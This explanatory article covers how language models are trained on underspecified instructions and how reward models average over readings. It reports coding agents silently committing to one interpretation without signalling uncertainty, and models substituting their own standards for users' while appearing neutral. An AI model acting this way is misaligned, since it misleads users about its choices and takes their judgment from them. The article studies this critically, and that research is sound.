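# Training language models on underspecified instructions that admit several legitimate readings

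## What an underspecified instruction is and how models are trained to answer one

An underspecified instruction leaves open something the answer depends on, so two careful people could carry it out differently and both be right. Such instructions are common. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) drew 1,000 random questions from AmbigQA, a collection built on real search queries. Of these, 575 were labeled "ambiguous", and each of those could be read as slightly more than four distinct questions on average.

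People leave details out because the listener can usually fill them in. For example, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Clarify When Necessary* that "She's from Boston" rarely means Boston, Georgia. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, also has to fill in missing details, and how it does so depends on its training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text (pretraining), then turn this text predictor into an assistant (post-training). Much of post-training scores each response with a single number, the reward, and adjusts the model to increase it. A single number poorly represents a response that is right for some of the people who typed the request and wrong for the rest. Researchers have only partly established how far this pushes models toward one interpretation, at which stage it does so, and how much it harms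 users who meant another.

### Readings

Zhang and Choi model a request $x$ as having a set of feasible outputs $Y$. The user intends one of them, $y^*$, and a probability distribution $P(y = y^* \mid x)$ describes how often users intend each one. For example, "Who won the US Open?" had two good answers in 2023, Coco Gauff if the user meant the women's singles and Novak Djokovic if the user meant the men's.

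A reading is a legitimate interpretation of an instruction that leads to a different answer from the other interpretations. Requiring different answers keeps the number of readings from growing with every rewording. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", where the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They require a clarified version of the question to have exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. Two clarified versions with the same answer count as one, so readings match correct answers one to one. This works well for short factual questions and database queries, but less well for a request such as "write a toast for my sister", where it is hard to say where one reading stops and the next begins.

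A request can have many correct answers without being underspecified. "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert" has dozens, but the user has no particular animal in mind, so any of them will do.

### Four problems that look alike

The wording of an instruction may be ambiguous. Su and Cardie sort such cases by what the wording leaves unspecified, such as the version ("Who played Annie?", with different actresses in 1982, 1999 and 2014), the place ("When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?") or the scope ("Where did fighting happen in WWI?").

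An instruction can also be clearly worded but lack a needed detail, as when someone asks for the right dose of a medicine without giving the patient's weight. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, and *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) use "underspecified" only for this case. The second paper points out that competing meanings are visible in the text but a missing detail is not, and that a model can fill in an assumed value and sound confident. The broader sense of the word covers both ambiguous wording and missing details, since in each case several answers are legitimate and something about the user determines which one fits.

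The two can still differ in practice. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, after making part of the task description vague or deleting it. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because agents paused to request information. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. When a constraint was deleted, completion was half a point higher than with full instructions, but every completed run failed the constraint check.

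Disagreement about values is different from underspecification. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses platforms that have models label posts as "hate speech", a term whose meaning people dispute. The moderator who wrote the prompt can't end that dispute by explaining what they meant, because the people whose posts are removed never agreed to that meaning. The distinction is not always clear. A parent who asks whether a film is "appropriate" for a child is also using a contested word, but the parent's own standards largely settle the answer.

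Finally, a model may lack the knowledge to give more than one answer. Tang and colleagues distinguish the number of correct answers a question admits ("world ambiguity") from the number a given model can produce ("model ambiguity"). A model whose training text covered only the 2016 *Jungle Book* will name Scarlett Johansson because it has no alternative to choose from. In their tests, larger models produced more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full number. This complicates the evidence on training, because when a model always gives the same answer, post-training may have pushed it there or it may never have been able to give another.

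Each problem needs its own response. Asking the user can resolve an ambiguous phrase or supply a missing detail, but it does not help with a dispute between other people or a gap in the model's knowledge. When the model lacks knowledge, it should look the answer up or decline. The usual confidence measures do not distinguish these cases. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one with key context removed. They tested 16 methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, using a score where 1 means the best possible ranking of answers and 0 means a ranking no better than chance. The best method on the single-answer questions scored 0.644. Its score fell to 0.392 on the questions with several acceptable answers, and to 0.427 when the researchers mixed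 the single-answer questions with the ones lacking context. All 16 methods got worse in both settings.

### A film query with two readings

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) has an example simple enough to use for every remedy. A user asks a film database to "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget." The budget can apply to both genres or only to thrillers. In SQL, the standard language for database queries, the two readings differ by one pair of brackets. A user who wants the budget applied only to thrillers expects to see every horror film, whatever it cost. If the model applies the budget to both genres, that user gets a shorter list in which every film is correct, with no sign that any are missing.

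Suppose that 60% of users mean both genres and 40% mean thrillers only. Answer A suits only the both-genres reading: it is worth 1 to those users and 0 to the others. Answer B suits only the thrillers-only reading, in the same way. Answer C covers both readings at the price of length, and is worth 0.7 to either user. These numbers are pure invention, and real ones would be less tidy. (The thrillers-only list contains every film on the other list, so it would have some value to anyone willing to sift it.)

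A model that receives this query can do one of five things:

- commit silently, giving A or B without comment;
- commit and state the assumption, for example by adding "taking the budget to apply to both genres";
- ask a clarifying question before doing the work;
- cover several readings in one response, as C does;
- vary its answer across samples, so that the same query sometimes yields A and sometimes B.

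| What the model does | Worth to a both-genres user | Worth to a thrillers-only user | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Always C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A in 60% of samples, B in 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Ask, then give A or B | 1 minus the cost of the question | 1 minus the cost of the question | 1 minus the cost of the question |

C has the best average of the three answers, although no user would pick it over the answer written for them. Stating the assumption has no row of its own because it does not change the value of the list, but it lets a user who meant the other reading notice the mistake and correct it. Sometimes it is fine to answer without stating an assumption or asking a question. Zhang and Choi argue that the right choice depends on how strongly one reading dominates and on how the user weighs speed against care.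 With a 95 to 5 split between readings, few people would welcome a question. But models seem to answer this way even when it does harm. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to underspecified queries into those that show no awareness of the gap, those that state an assumption and those that ask. Responses that showed no awareness were the largest group for every agent, although answer quality dropped on a large share of these queries.

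### The stages of training

After pretraining, a model does little except continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a large pretrained model completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then drifting into governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Post-training recipes vary, but the open ones tend to follow the order in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models: fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning, then reinforcement learning.

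**Supervised fine-tuning.** Developers collect requests with good responses and adjust the model to make each word of those responses more probable. The loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the same as in pretraining, except that it leaves out the words of the request. It does not favour a single answer. If 60% of the demonstrations for the film query gave A and 40% gave B, the loss would be lowest for a model that gave A 60% of the time. But a request often appears only once in the data, with a response whose writer has already settled the open detail.

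**Pairwise preferences and the reward model.** Next, people or other models compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. A reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, learns to predict these choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

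If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that judges will split evenly between them. If one leads by 1, it predicts that 73% of judges will prefer that response, and if it leads by 2, 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the comparisons. The formula has no variable for which reading of the instruction a judge had in mind.

**Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.** The model now writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) walk through this loop in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. In the usual notation, training maximises

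$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty. It takes the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become and averages that over the responses the model now gives. A model that starts at 60% A and 40% B incurs a divergence of 0.23 if it moves to 90% A, and of 0.51 if it moves to A every time. The coefficient $\beta$ multiplies that figure, so a larger $\beta$ means a stronger pull back towards the starting model. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases its score without restraint can end up producing bad text that scores well.

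This loop can only reinforce what the model produces. Clay and colleagues trained models to output one exact film quotation, with a reward only for a full match. A model that began with about a 3.5% probability of producing the quotation learned the task after roughly 40 steps without progress, while a smaller one that began at about 0.5% never learned it. Rewards that give partial credit can avoid this problem. The task is a toy, but it is presumably just as hard to reinforce a clarifying question that a model almost never asks.

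**Direct preference optimisation (DPO).** DPO works from the same kind of comparisons but needs neither a separate reward model nor a sampling loop. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Both responses in a pair share the same $Z$, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes their difference. What remains is a loss written entirely in the model's own probabilities, with $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one:

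$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. Lambert notes that, as a side effect, training often lowers the probability of both responses, the rejected one faster, and that the freed probability may go to responses nobody compared.

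**Reinforcement learning on checkable answers.** For mathematics, code and similar tasks, a program that checks the result can replace the reward model. A common algorithm here is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It draws a group of responses to one request and scores each against the rest:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

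Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose that the checker for the film query runs the SQL and compares the output with a single stored result, the both-genres one. In a group of ten, six responses give A and score 1, and four give B and score 0. Each A then has an advantage of +0.82 and each B one of −1.22, so the update makes B less likely even though it was a legitimate answer. This case is realistic, since Saparina and Lapata observe that standard text-to-SQL datasets often record one interpretation where several queries are equally plausible. According to Lambert, many recipes for this stage switch off the KL penalty, so it can't be relied on to keep B's probability from falling.

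The balance between training stages has changed considerably. In Lambert's account, InstructGPT, OpenAI's model from 2022, used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million demonstrations, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Since then, reinforcement learning has taken up a fast-growing share of computing power, and several developers now train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one model at the end. A finding about the "preference stage" of one model may therefore not apply to another.

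### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Where people disagree about values, a model has no single intended answer to find. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can accommodate the disagreement. Under Overton pluralism, one response sets out the whole range of reasonable answers (the name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinion a public finds acceptable at a given time). Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully follows whichever perspective someone specifies. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, measured across many samples.

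Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three with one question: should the city expand car-free streets? An Overton response presents the cases for expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and making no change. A steerable model, told to put access for people with limited mobility first, consistently bases its argument on that priority. If, for example, 50% of residents hold the first position, 30% the second and 20% the third, a distributional model gives each position in the same share of its samples.

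They also insist on naming the people whose judgements set the target. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size favour some option. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall 50-50 split, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

Saparina and Lapata apply the same vocabulary to ambiguous requests. For the film query, C is the Overton response. A model that follows the added remark "the budget is only for the thrillers" is steerable. A model that gives A in 60% of samples and B in 40% is distributional, which is what a researcher simulating a survey needs. It serves a person looking for a film less well, because its answers are worth 0.52 on average, while always giving A is worth 0.6.

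## Choices models make silently on the user's behalf

Code is a good place to look for silent choices, because anyone can run two programs on the same inputs and compare what they do. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) compared the programs a model wrote when given the same underspecified task several times. On at least half of the altered tasks in the study's main benchmark, all ten programs behaved identically. Many researchers expect the programs to differ in such cases, and the differences to reveal that the task was underspecified.

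### Ten programs with the same behaviour

Exercise 294 in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to write a function that finds the maximum value in a heterogeneous list, meaning one that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The description doesn't specify what "maximum" means for such a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a function that returns the largest number, whole or decimal, every time, but the exercise's tests accept only the largest whole number. A user who wanted the whole number would get code that runs without errors but sometimes returns the wrong value.

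That gap was already in the exercise. To study gaps systematically, Richter and Papadakis reused altered versions of 378 MBPP exercises from earlier work. The ambiguous versions allow several interpretations, the incomplete ones omit a requirement, and the contradictory ones contain conflicting requirements. For the film query, the equivalents would be leaving it unclear which genres the budget covers, omitting the budget figure, and requesting films that cost both under 20M and over 30M. The study also used underspecified versions of 164 HumanEval exercises and 182 LiveCodeBench competition problems.

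For each description, the researchers sampled programs from a model one at a time, usually up to ten. They ran each program on the benchmark's test inputs and grouped programs whose outputs matched on every input. They stopped sampling as soon as a second group appeared. If all ten programs landed in one group, they counted the task as a "semantic collapse". The collapse is benign if the shared behaviour is the one the original exercise intended and detrimental if every program fails the original tests, but nobody can tell which it is from the programs alone.

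The table gives the percentage of altered MBPP tasks that collapsed at ten samples.

| Model | Ambiguous | Incomplete | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.8 | 66.1 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.3 | 56.1 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.0 | 50.3 | 57.4 |

The assumption had some basis, since the programs disagreed with each other 2.79 times as much on average on the altered benchmarks as on the originals. But on a large group of the altered tasks, they did not disagree at all.

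Between 23% and 55% of the altered MBPP tasks ended in detrimental collapse, depending on the model and the alteration, compared with at least 10% of the original tasks. The increase is more informative than the level, because ten programs with the same bug also count as a detrimental collapse, even when the task has only one legitimate reading. Shared bugs probably explain the LiveCodeBench results, where 18% to 32% of the original problems ended in detrimental collapse and altering the wording made almost no difference. Those problems are hard, and the models seem to have failed them in the same way each time. It is also unfair to call a program wrong for missing an intention that someone deleted from the description, but the user gets no sign that anything was missing.

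Even "no sign" needs a qualification, because all the study's measures come from running the programs. A response with the note "this assumes you want decimals included" would score the same as one without it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* provides better evidence on this point, finding that research agents most often responded to underspecified queries with no awareness of the gap. All three models in the study also date from 2025, and the strongest current ones may behave differently.

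### Why sampling again often fails to reveal the gap

Several methods depend on variation between samples. ClarifyGPT samples several programs, groups them by behaviour, and asks the user a question if there is more than one group. Other methods use the groups to repair a faulty task description, or treat agreement as a sign that the code is correct. None of these methods can detect an ambiguity when all the samples follow the same reading.

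Richter and Papadakis simulated ClarifyGPT's conversations with GPT-4.1-mini, while a second model that knew the intended program played the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% after about four, compared with about 76% when the model had the original descriptions. Depending on the benchmark, the model wrote a wrong program without asking any question on between 11% and 49.7% of tasks.

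The method can only generate questions about differences between sampled programs, so its questions were sometimes about the wrong thing. If two programs share a misreading but differ in how they treat an empty list, the user gets a question about empty lists. One round of questions removed the disagreement without correcting the misreading, so the share of MBPP tasks where all samples agreed on a wrong program rose to between 37.3% and 76.5%.

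More samples would help, but it takes a lot of them. Suppose the model gives some other behaviour with total probability $\epsilon$. The chance that $k$ samples all miss it is $(1-\epsilon)^k$, so to keep that chance below $\delta$ the number of samples must be

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\epsilon)} \right\rceil$$

If a model writes the same program ten times, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would do something else less than about 26% of the time. A model that answers the film query with A in 60% of samples and B in 40% would give ten identical answers only 0.6% of the time. A model that gives A in 90% of samples would do so 35% of the time, even though it can still give B.

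Qwen3-32B's collapse rate on ambiguous tasks fell from 73.0% with ten samples to 23.8% with 25, so for about half of these tasks ten programs were too few to show a second behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell only from 59.8% to 52.6%. Bringing the chance of an unseen behaviour below 1% takes about 300 samples per task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that would raise the price of running the 378 exercises from $1.30 to more than $391.

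Disagreement between samples is thus good evidence that something is wrong, but agreement does little to rule out a problem. This fits Goloburda and colleagues' finding that uncertainty measures become less reliable on such questions.

### Silent choices in everyday use

Exercises with deliberate gaps may not resemble real requests. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects. The developers chose to install a tool that logs these sessions, so they are probably keener on coding agents than most developers.

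Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns. Its users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back afterwards in 45.7%, by correcting the result, rejecting it or reporting that it did not work. Baumann and colleagues also report that agents rarely signalled uncertainty, and that users usually discovered errors only when they inspected the output.

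These results don't establish that the agent should have asked far more often. The researchers did not label which prompts left something open, so nobody knows how many of the other 97% of turns called for a question. Plenty of pushback is also unrelated to how the agent interpreted the prompt, such as when a user reports a bug. The 3% figure is itself uncertain, because an earlier Anthropic study by McCain and colleagues found that the agent stopped in a much larger share of turns.

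The sessions show that users often have firm wishes that the agent has to discover. The researchers sorted sessions by user type. Some users are "vague requesters", who leave out details and are happy for the agent to decide. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent's work closely, so a wrong silent choice means another round of correction.

People often leave security requirements unstated. The researchers ran an automatic scanner on each project before and after every change. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, changes introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when humans wrote all of it. This does not show that asking the user about security would have prevented any of the vulnerabilities. The projects may also have differed, and some users may have checked the code more carefully than others.

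Silent choices also cause trouble for anyone who builds a product that relies on them. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied requirements that developers leave out of their prompts. Models guessed these requirements correctly in 41.1% of cases. But underspecified prompts were twice as likely to get worse when the developer switched models or edited the prompt, and accuracy sometimes dropped by more than 20%.

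A choice can be very stable across samples from one model and still change with the next. Suppose a film service relies on a model that always applies the budget to both genres, and its replacement applies it only to thrillers. Because the developer never wrote the requirement down, the new model breaks no instruction, and tests are unlikely to catch the change.

Yang and colleagues found that writing every requirement into the prompt did not consistently help, because requirements can conflict and models have a limited ability to follow many at once. Their method, which chooses which requirements to include and how to include them, improved results by 4.8% on average over the alternatives they tried.

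### Harms beyond a wrong answer

In the film example, the worst outcome is a list with some films missing. More is at stake when people argue about what the open word means. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model picks one of several legitimate meanings of a term, bypassing the human discussion that would normally decide between them. They describe nine harms that can follow.

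Three harms concern what people lose when they do not work out the meaning themselves. The first is "deliberative closure", the loss of a reason to reflect, as when a museum chatbot gives visitors the interpretation of a painting. The second is "pedagogical erosion", the loss of skills that come from struggling with an open question. In one tutorial, a Khan Academy chatbot told students what the green light in *The Great Gatsby* stands for, as if critics had settled it. The third is "displacement of interpretive authority". In 2023 an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depict "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue. What that legal phrase meant in practice then depended on a company's model, which no voter or court had authorised to define it.

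Two more of these choices concern the answer itself. In "epistemic narrowing", the user never learns that other interpretations existed, or the model gives a borderline case a definite label without showing how borderline it was. In "normative smuggling", the model's standards replace the user's but appear neutral. For example, an employer who asks for the most "qualified" applicants gets a list ranked by someone else's idea of a qualification.

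The remaining four build up across society:

- "interpretive lock-in", where a model's first interpretation becomes the default because people reuse its output, for example as the correct labels in a test set;
- "monoculture", where different models all resolve a term in the same way;
- "breakdown of shared meaning", where groups get different resolutions of the same word, or where a vague term that let people cooperate becomes too precise for some of them to accept;
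- "diminished tolerance for ambiguity", where people get used to having a machine settle things.

Epistemic narrowing is the harm that best fits ordinary underspecified instructions such as the film query. Most of the other harms occur only when a word's meaning is contested.

The taxonomy is an argument with examples and does not measure how often any of this happens. The evidence for some of the harms comes from studies of students or judges, but the evidence for diminished tolerance is popular commentary. Two of the harms are also in tension. Monoculture requires models to agree, yet Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite work in which different models applied incompatible definitions of "hate speech". Models could agree on some words and differ on others, and it would be useful to know which.

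People and institutions settle ambiguous terms all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to treat models differently. One model answers a vast number of people, so its habits affect all of them. Its answers are written in polished prose that people tend to treat as final. And it usually doesn't give reasons or allow appeals, as a court must. They accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful, and object only when one of the harms follows.

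### When a silent choice is fine, and when to state it

Many silent choices are welcome. On the underspecified HumanEval exercises, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the same program all ten times for 76.2% of tasks, but this collapse was detrimental in only 11.0% of all tasks. So in about six out of seven collapses, the model settled on what the exercise's author wanted. The descriptions still contained sample inputs and outputs, which made up for much of the missing wording. Asking the user about each gap would mostly have wasted their time.

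In the film query, always giving A is worth 0.6 on average, so a clarifying question that reduces the value to each user by $c$ is better when $c$ is below 0.4. If 95% of users meant both genres, asking would be better only when $c$ is below 0.05. A model that asks about everything would therefore annoy a lot of people for little gain.

A model can also give A and state the assumption. Suppose that reading the note costs nothing, and that a thrillers-only user who sees it can get the right list at a cost $d$. If a share $q$ of those users notice the note, the average value is

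$$0.6 + 0.4\,q\,(1-d)$$

With $q=1$ and $d=0.2$, stating the assumption is worth 0.92, while asking a question with the same penalty of 0.2 is worth 0.8. Stating the assumption is better because only the users who meant something else lose anything. If half of those users overlook the note, the value falls to 0.76 and asking is slightly better.

Whether it is enough for a model to note its assumption depends on whether people read the note and how hard the work is to redo. A list of films takes seconds to replace, but an hour of an agent's work built on the wrong assumption is much harder to correct, and a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to reverse. The model can write the note only if it recognises that it is making an assumption, which it won't do if it has only one reading available.

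### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The early-2025 version included a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI has put more weight on independence for agents. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), it expects them to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

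The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models should use judgment in situations the specific instruction does not address, while staying faithful to what people intend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the new text with the old, writes in his summary, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), that a model given an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can, and seek clarification as needed. For the film query, that would favour answer C. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, because this replaces the person's judgment with the model's own.

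A new part of OpenAI's Model Spec covers context, such as memories of past conversations. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the model to disclose its assumption or ask, instead of deciding silently, when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. The example is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details have changed.

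This is sensible and agrees with the arithmetic above, because a mistaken payment is so hard to undo. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult ones. The bank example fits that complaint, since almost anyone would want to be asked there. The film query is harder because a mistake does little harm and a question is a minor nuisance.

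OpenAI also changed its rule on side effects so that users can now explicitly override it, which they formally could not do before. Mowshowitz cites an assessment by Claude Opus that this makes no practical difference.

A published policy does not show how a model actually behaves, and both companies acknowledge this. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* the final authority on its vision for Claude, but accepts that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to that vision.

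### Whether post-training causes the collapse

Richter and Papadakis tested finished models, so their results do not show where the preference for one reading came from. It may have come from reward training or the fine-tuning examples. It could also have come from pretraining. If most of the Python code on the internet that takes a maximum from mixed data compares all the numbers, a model could learn that habit before post-training begins. The model may also never have been able to produce the other reading.

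Some of the collapse comes from the temperature at which people run the model, a setting that controls how often it picks less probable words. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 for GPT-4.1-mini, detrimental collapse on the original MBPP exercises fell from 15.1% to 10.3%. The model could produce other behaviours on some of these exercises, but the low setting had kept them from appearing.

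The real-use figures are also hard to trace to training, because how often Claude Code asks presumably depends on Anthropic's standing instructions as well as on how Anthropic trained the underlying model.

Finding the cause would require giving the same underspecified prompts to a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) and to the checkpoints saved after each later stage. Olmo 3 would suit this because its developers release those checkpoints. The test should estimate the probability of each reading, because a yes-or-no test with ten samples is too coarse. A base model that already gives A 97% of the time would produce ten identical answers in 74% of tests, so it would look collapsed before any reward-based training.

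Base models only continue text, so researchers usually show them a few worked examples first. If every example with a budget applies it to the whole list rather than to each item, the examples determine which reading the model uses. A careful study would include equal numbers of examples for each reading.

If B keeps its 40% share through fine-tuning and then disappears during reinforcement learning, the reward is probably the cause. If B is already rare in the base model, reinforcement learning had little of it to remove, and a better reward would have to make B more common.

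## How a reward model averages over readings, and rewards that keep the disagreement

Reward training can remove answer B from a model's output only if the reward scores B below A. In preference training, a labeller who applies the budget to both genres picks A over B, and one who applies it only to thrillers picks B over A. The dataset does not record which reading each labeller used, so the reward model has to fit one set of scores to both kinds of choice.

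Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean information that affects a labeller's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The labeller's reading is one example, along with their identity, the instructions they followed, and inattention.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough estimate of how often people disagree about responses because they read the prompt differently. The researchers examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. After reviewing samples of these diverging pairs by hand, the researchers attributed 20% and 22% of them, respectively, to an underspecified task. For example, given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server," one response introduced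 itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited. These figures imply that different readings contribute to disagreement on roughly 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. A pair can have several causes of disagreement; length was about twice as common a cause as underspecification, and errors in the responses were a cause in 14% and 24% of the diverging pairs. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so it contains even fewer disagreements caused by different readings.

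### Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved what a reward model learns from such data. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating the alternatives:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of candidate responses and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of labellers who pick $a$ over $b$. The Borda count is named after a voting rule that works the same way. The theorem is that Bradley-Terry training scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count.

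The proof is short. At the lowest point of the loss, its slope with respect to each score is zero, which gives one equation per response:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for $a$, and the right side is the number it actually gets. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins because $\sigma$ is increasing. So it also has more actual wins, and the two rankings are the same.

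The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model but has the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this method implicitly fits the same differences in reward.

Suppose that 60% of labellers give the film query the both-genres reading and 40% the thrillers-only reading, and that each picks the answer worth more under their own reading.

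| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (both genres) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B (thrillers only) | 40% | – | 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C (covers both) | 40% | 60% | – | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Solving the equations gives a reward of about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. The reward model therefore scores silently committing to A above the answer that would serve users better on average, and reinforcement learning then makes A more likely.

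The mistake happens because a comparison records which option won but not by how much. When A is chosen over C, each user who likes both genres gains 0.3 and each user who likes only thrillers loses 0.7. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more serious example, a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs.

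No better way of fitting the comparisons can fully solve this. Suppose C were a clumsy answer worth only 0.4 to everyone. Every labeller would still make the same choices, but A would now be better than C on average. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which response has the higher average usefulness. Numerical ratings can, provided that people use the scale in the same way. A model that predicts ratings by least squares converges to the average, which would be 0.7 for C in the original example.

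The voting rule also rewards dishonesty. If more than half of the thrillers-only labellers claimed to prefer C to B, C's Borda count would rise above 0.6 and C would come first, a much better result for them than A. Paid labellers have little reason to do this, but a company that trains on its users' feedback might worry more.

Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. A still comes first, then C, then B. But a 60 to 40 split is now recorded as unanimous, so a reward model can't distinguish it from a 95 to 5 split, where committing to A would be sensible.

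### When the covering answer would win

The result for the film query depends on how labellers behave. Suppose some of them notice both readings and rank the answers by average usefulness, which puts C first, then A, then B. If more than one in six labellers do this, C overtakes A. That share seems achievable, since a line in the labelling instructions might be enough to make people look for a second reading.

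For A to stay ahead, labellers also have to be fairly decisive. Suppose instead that each labeller follows the Bradley-Terry formula under their own reading, so that their choices are less consistent when the difference between two responses is small. The 40% who find A useless then reject it almost every time, while the 60% who find it slightly better than C sometimes pick C. A stays ahead only if both-genres labellers choose it over C at least about 86% of the time. Inconsistent choices help here because the data then contain some information about the size of a preference.

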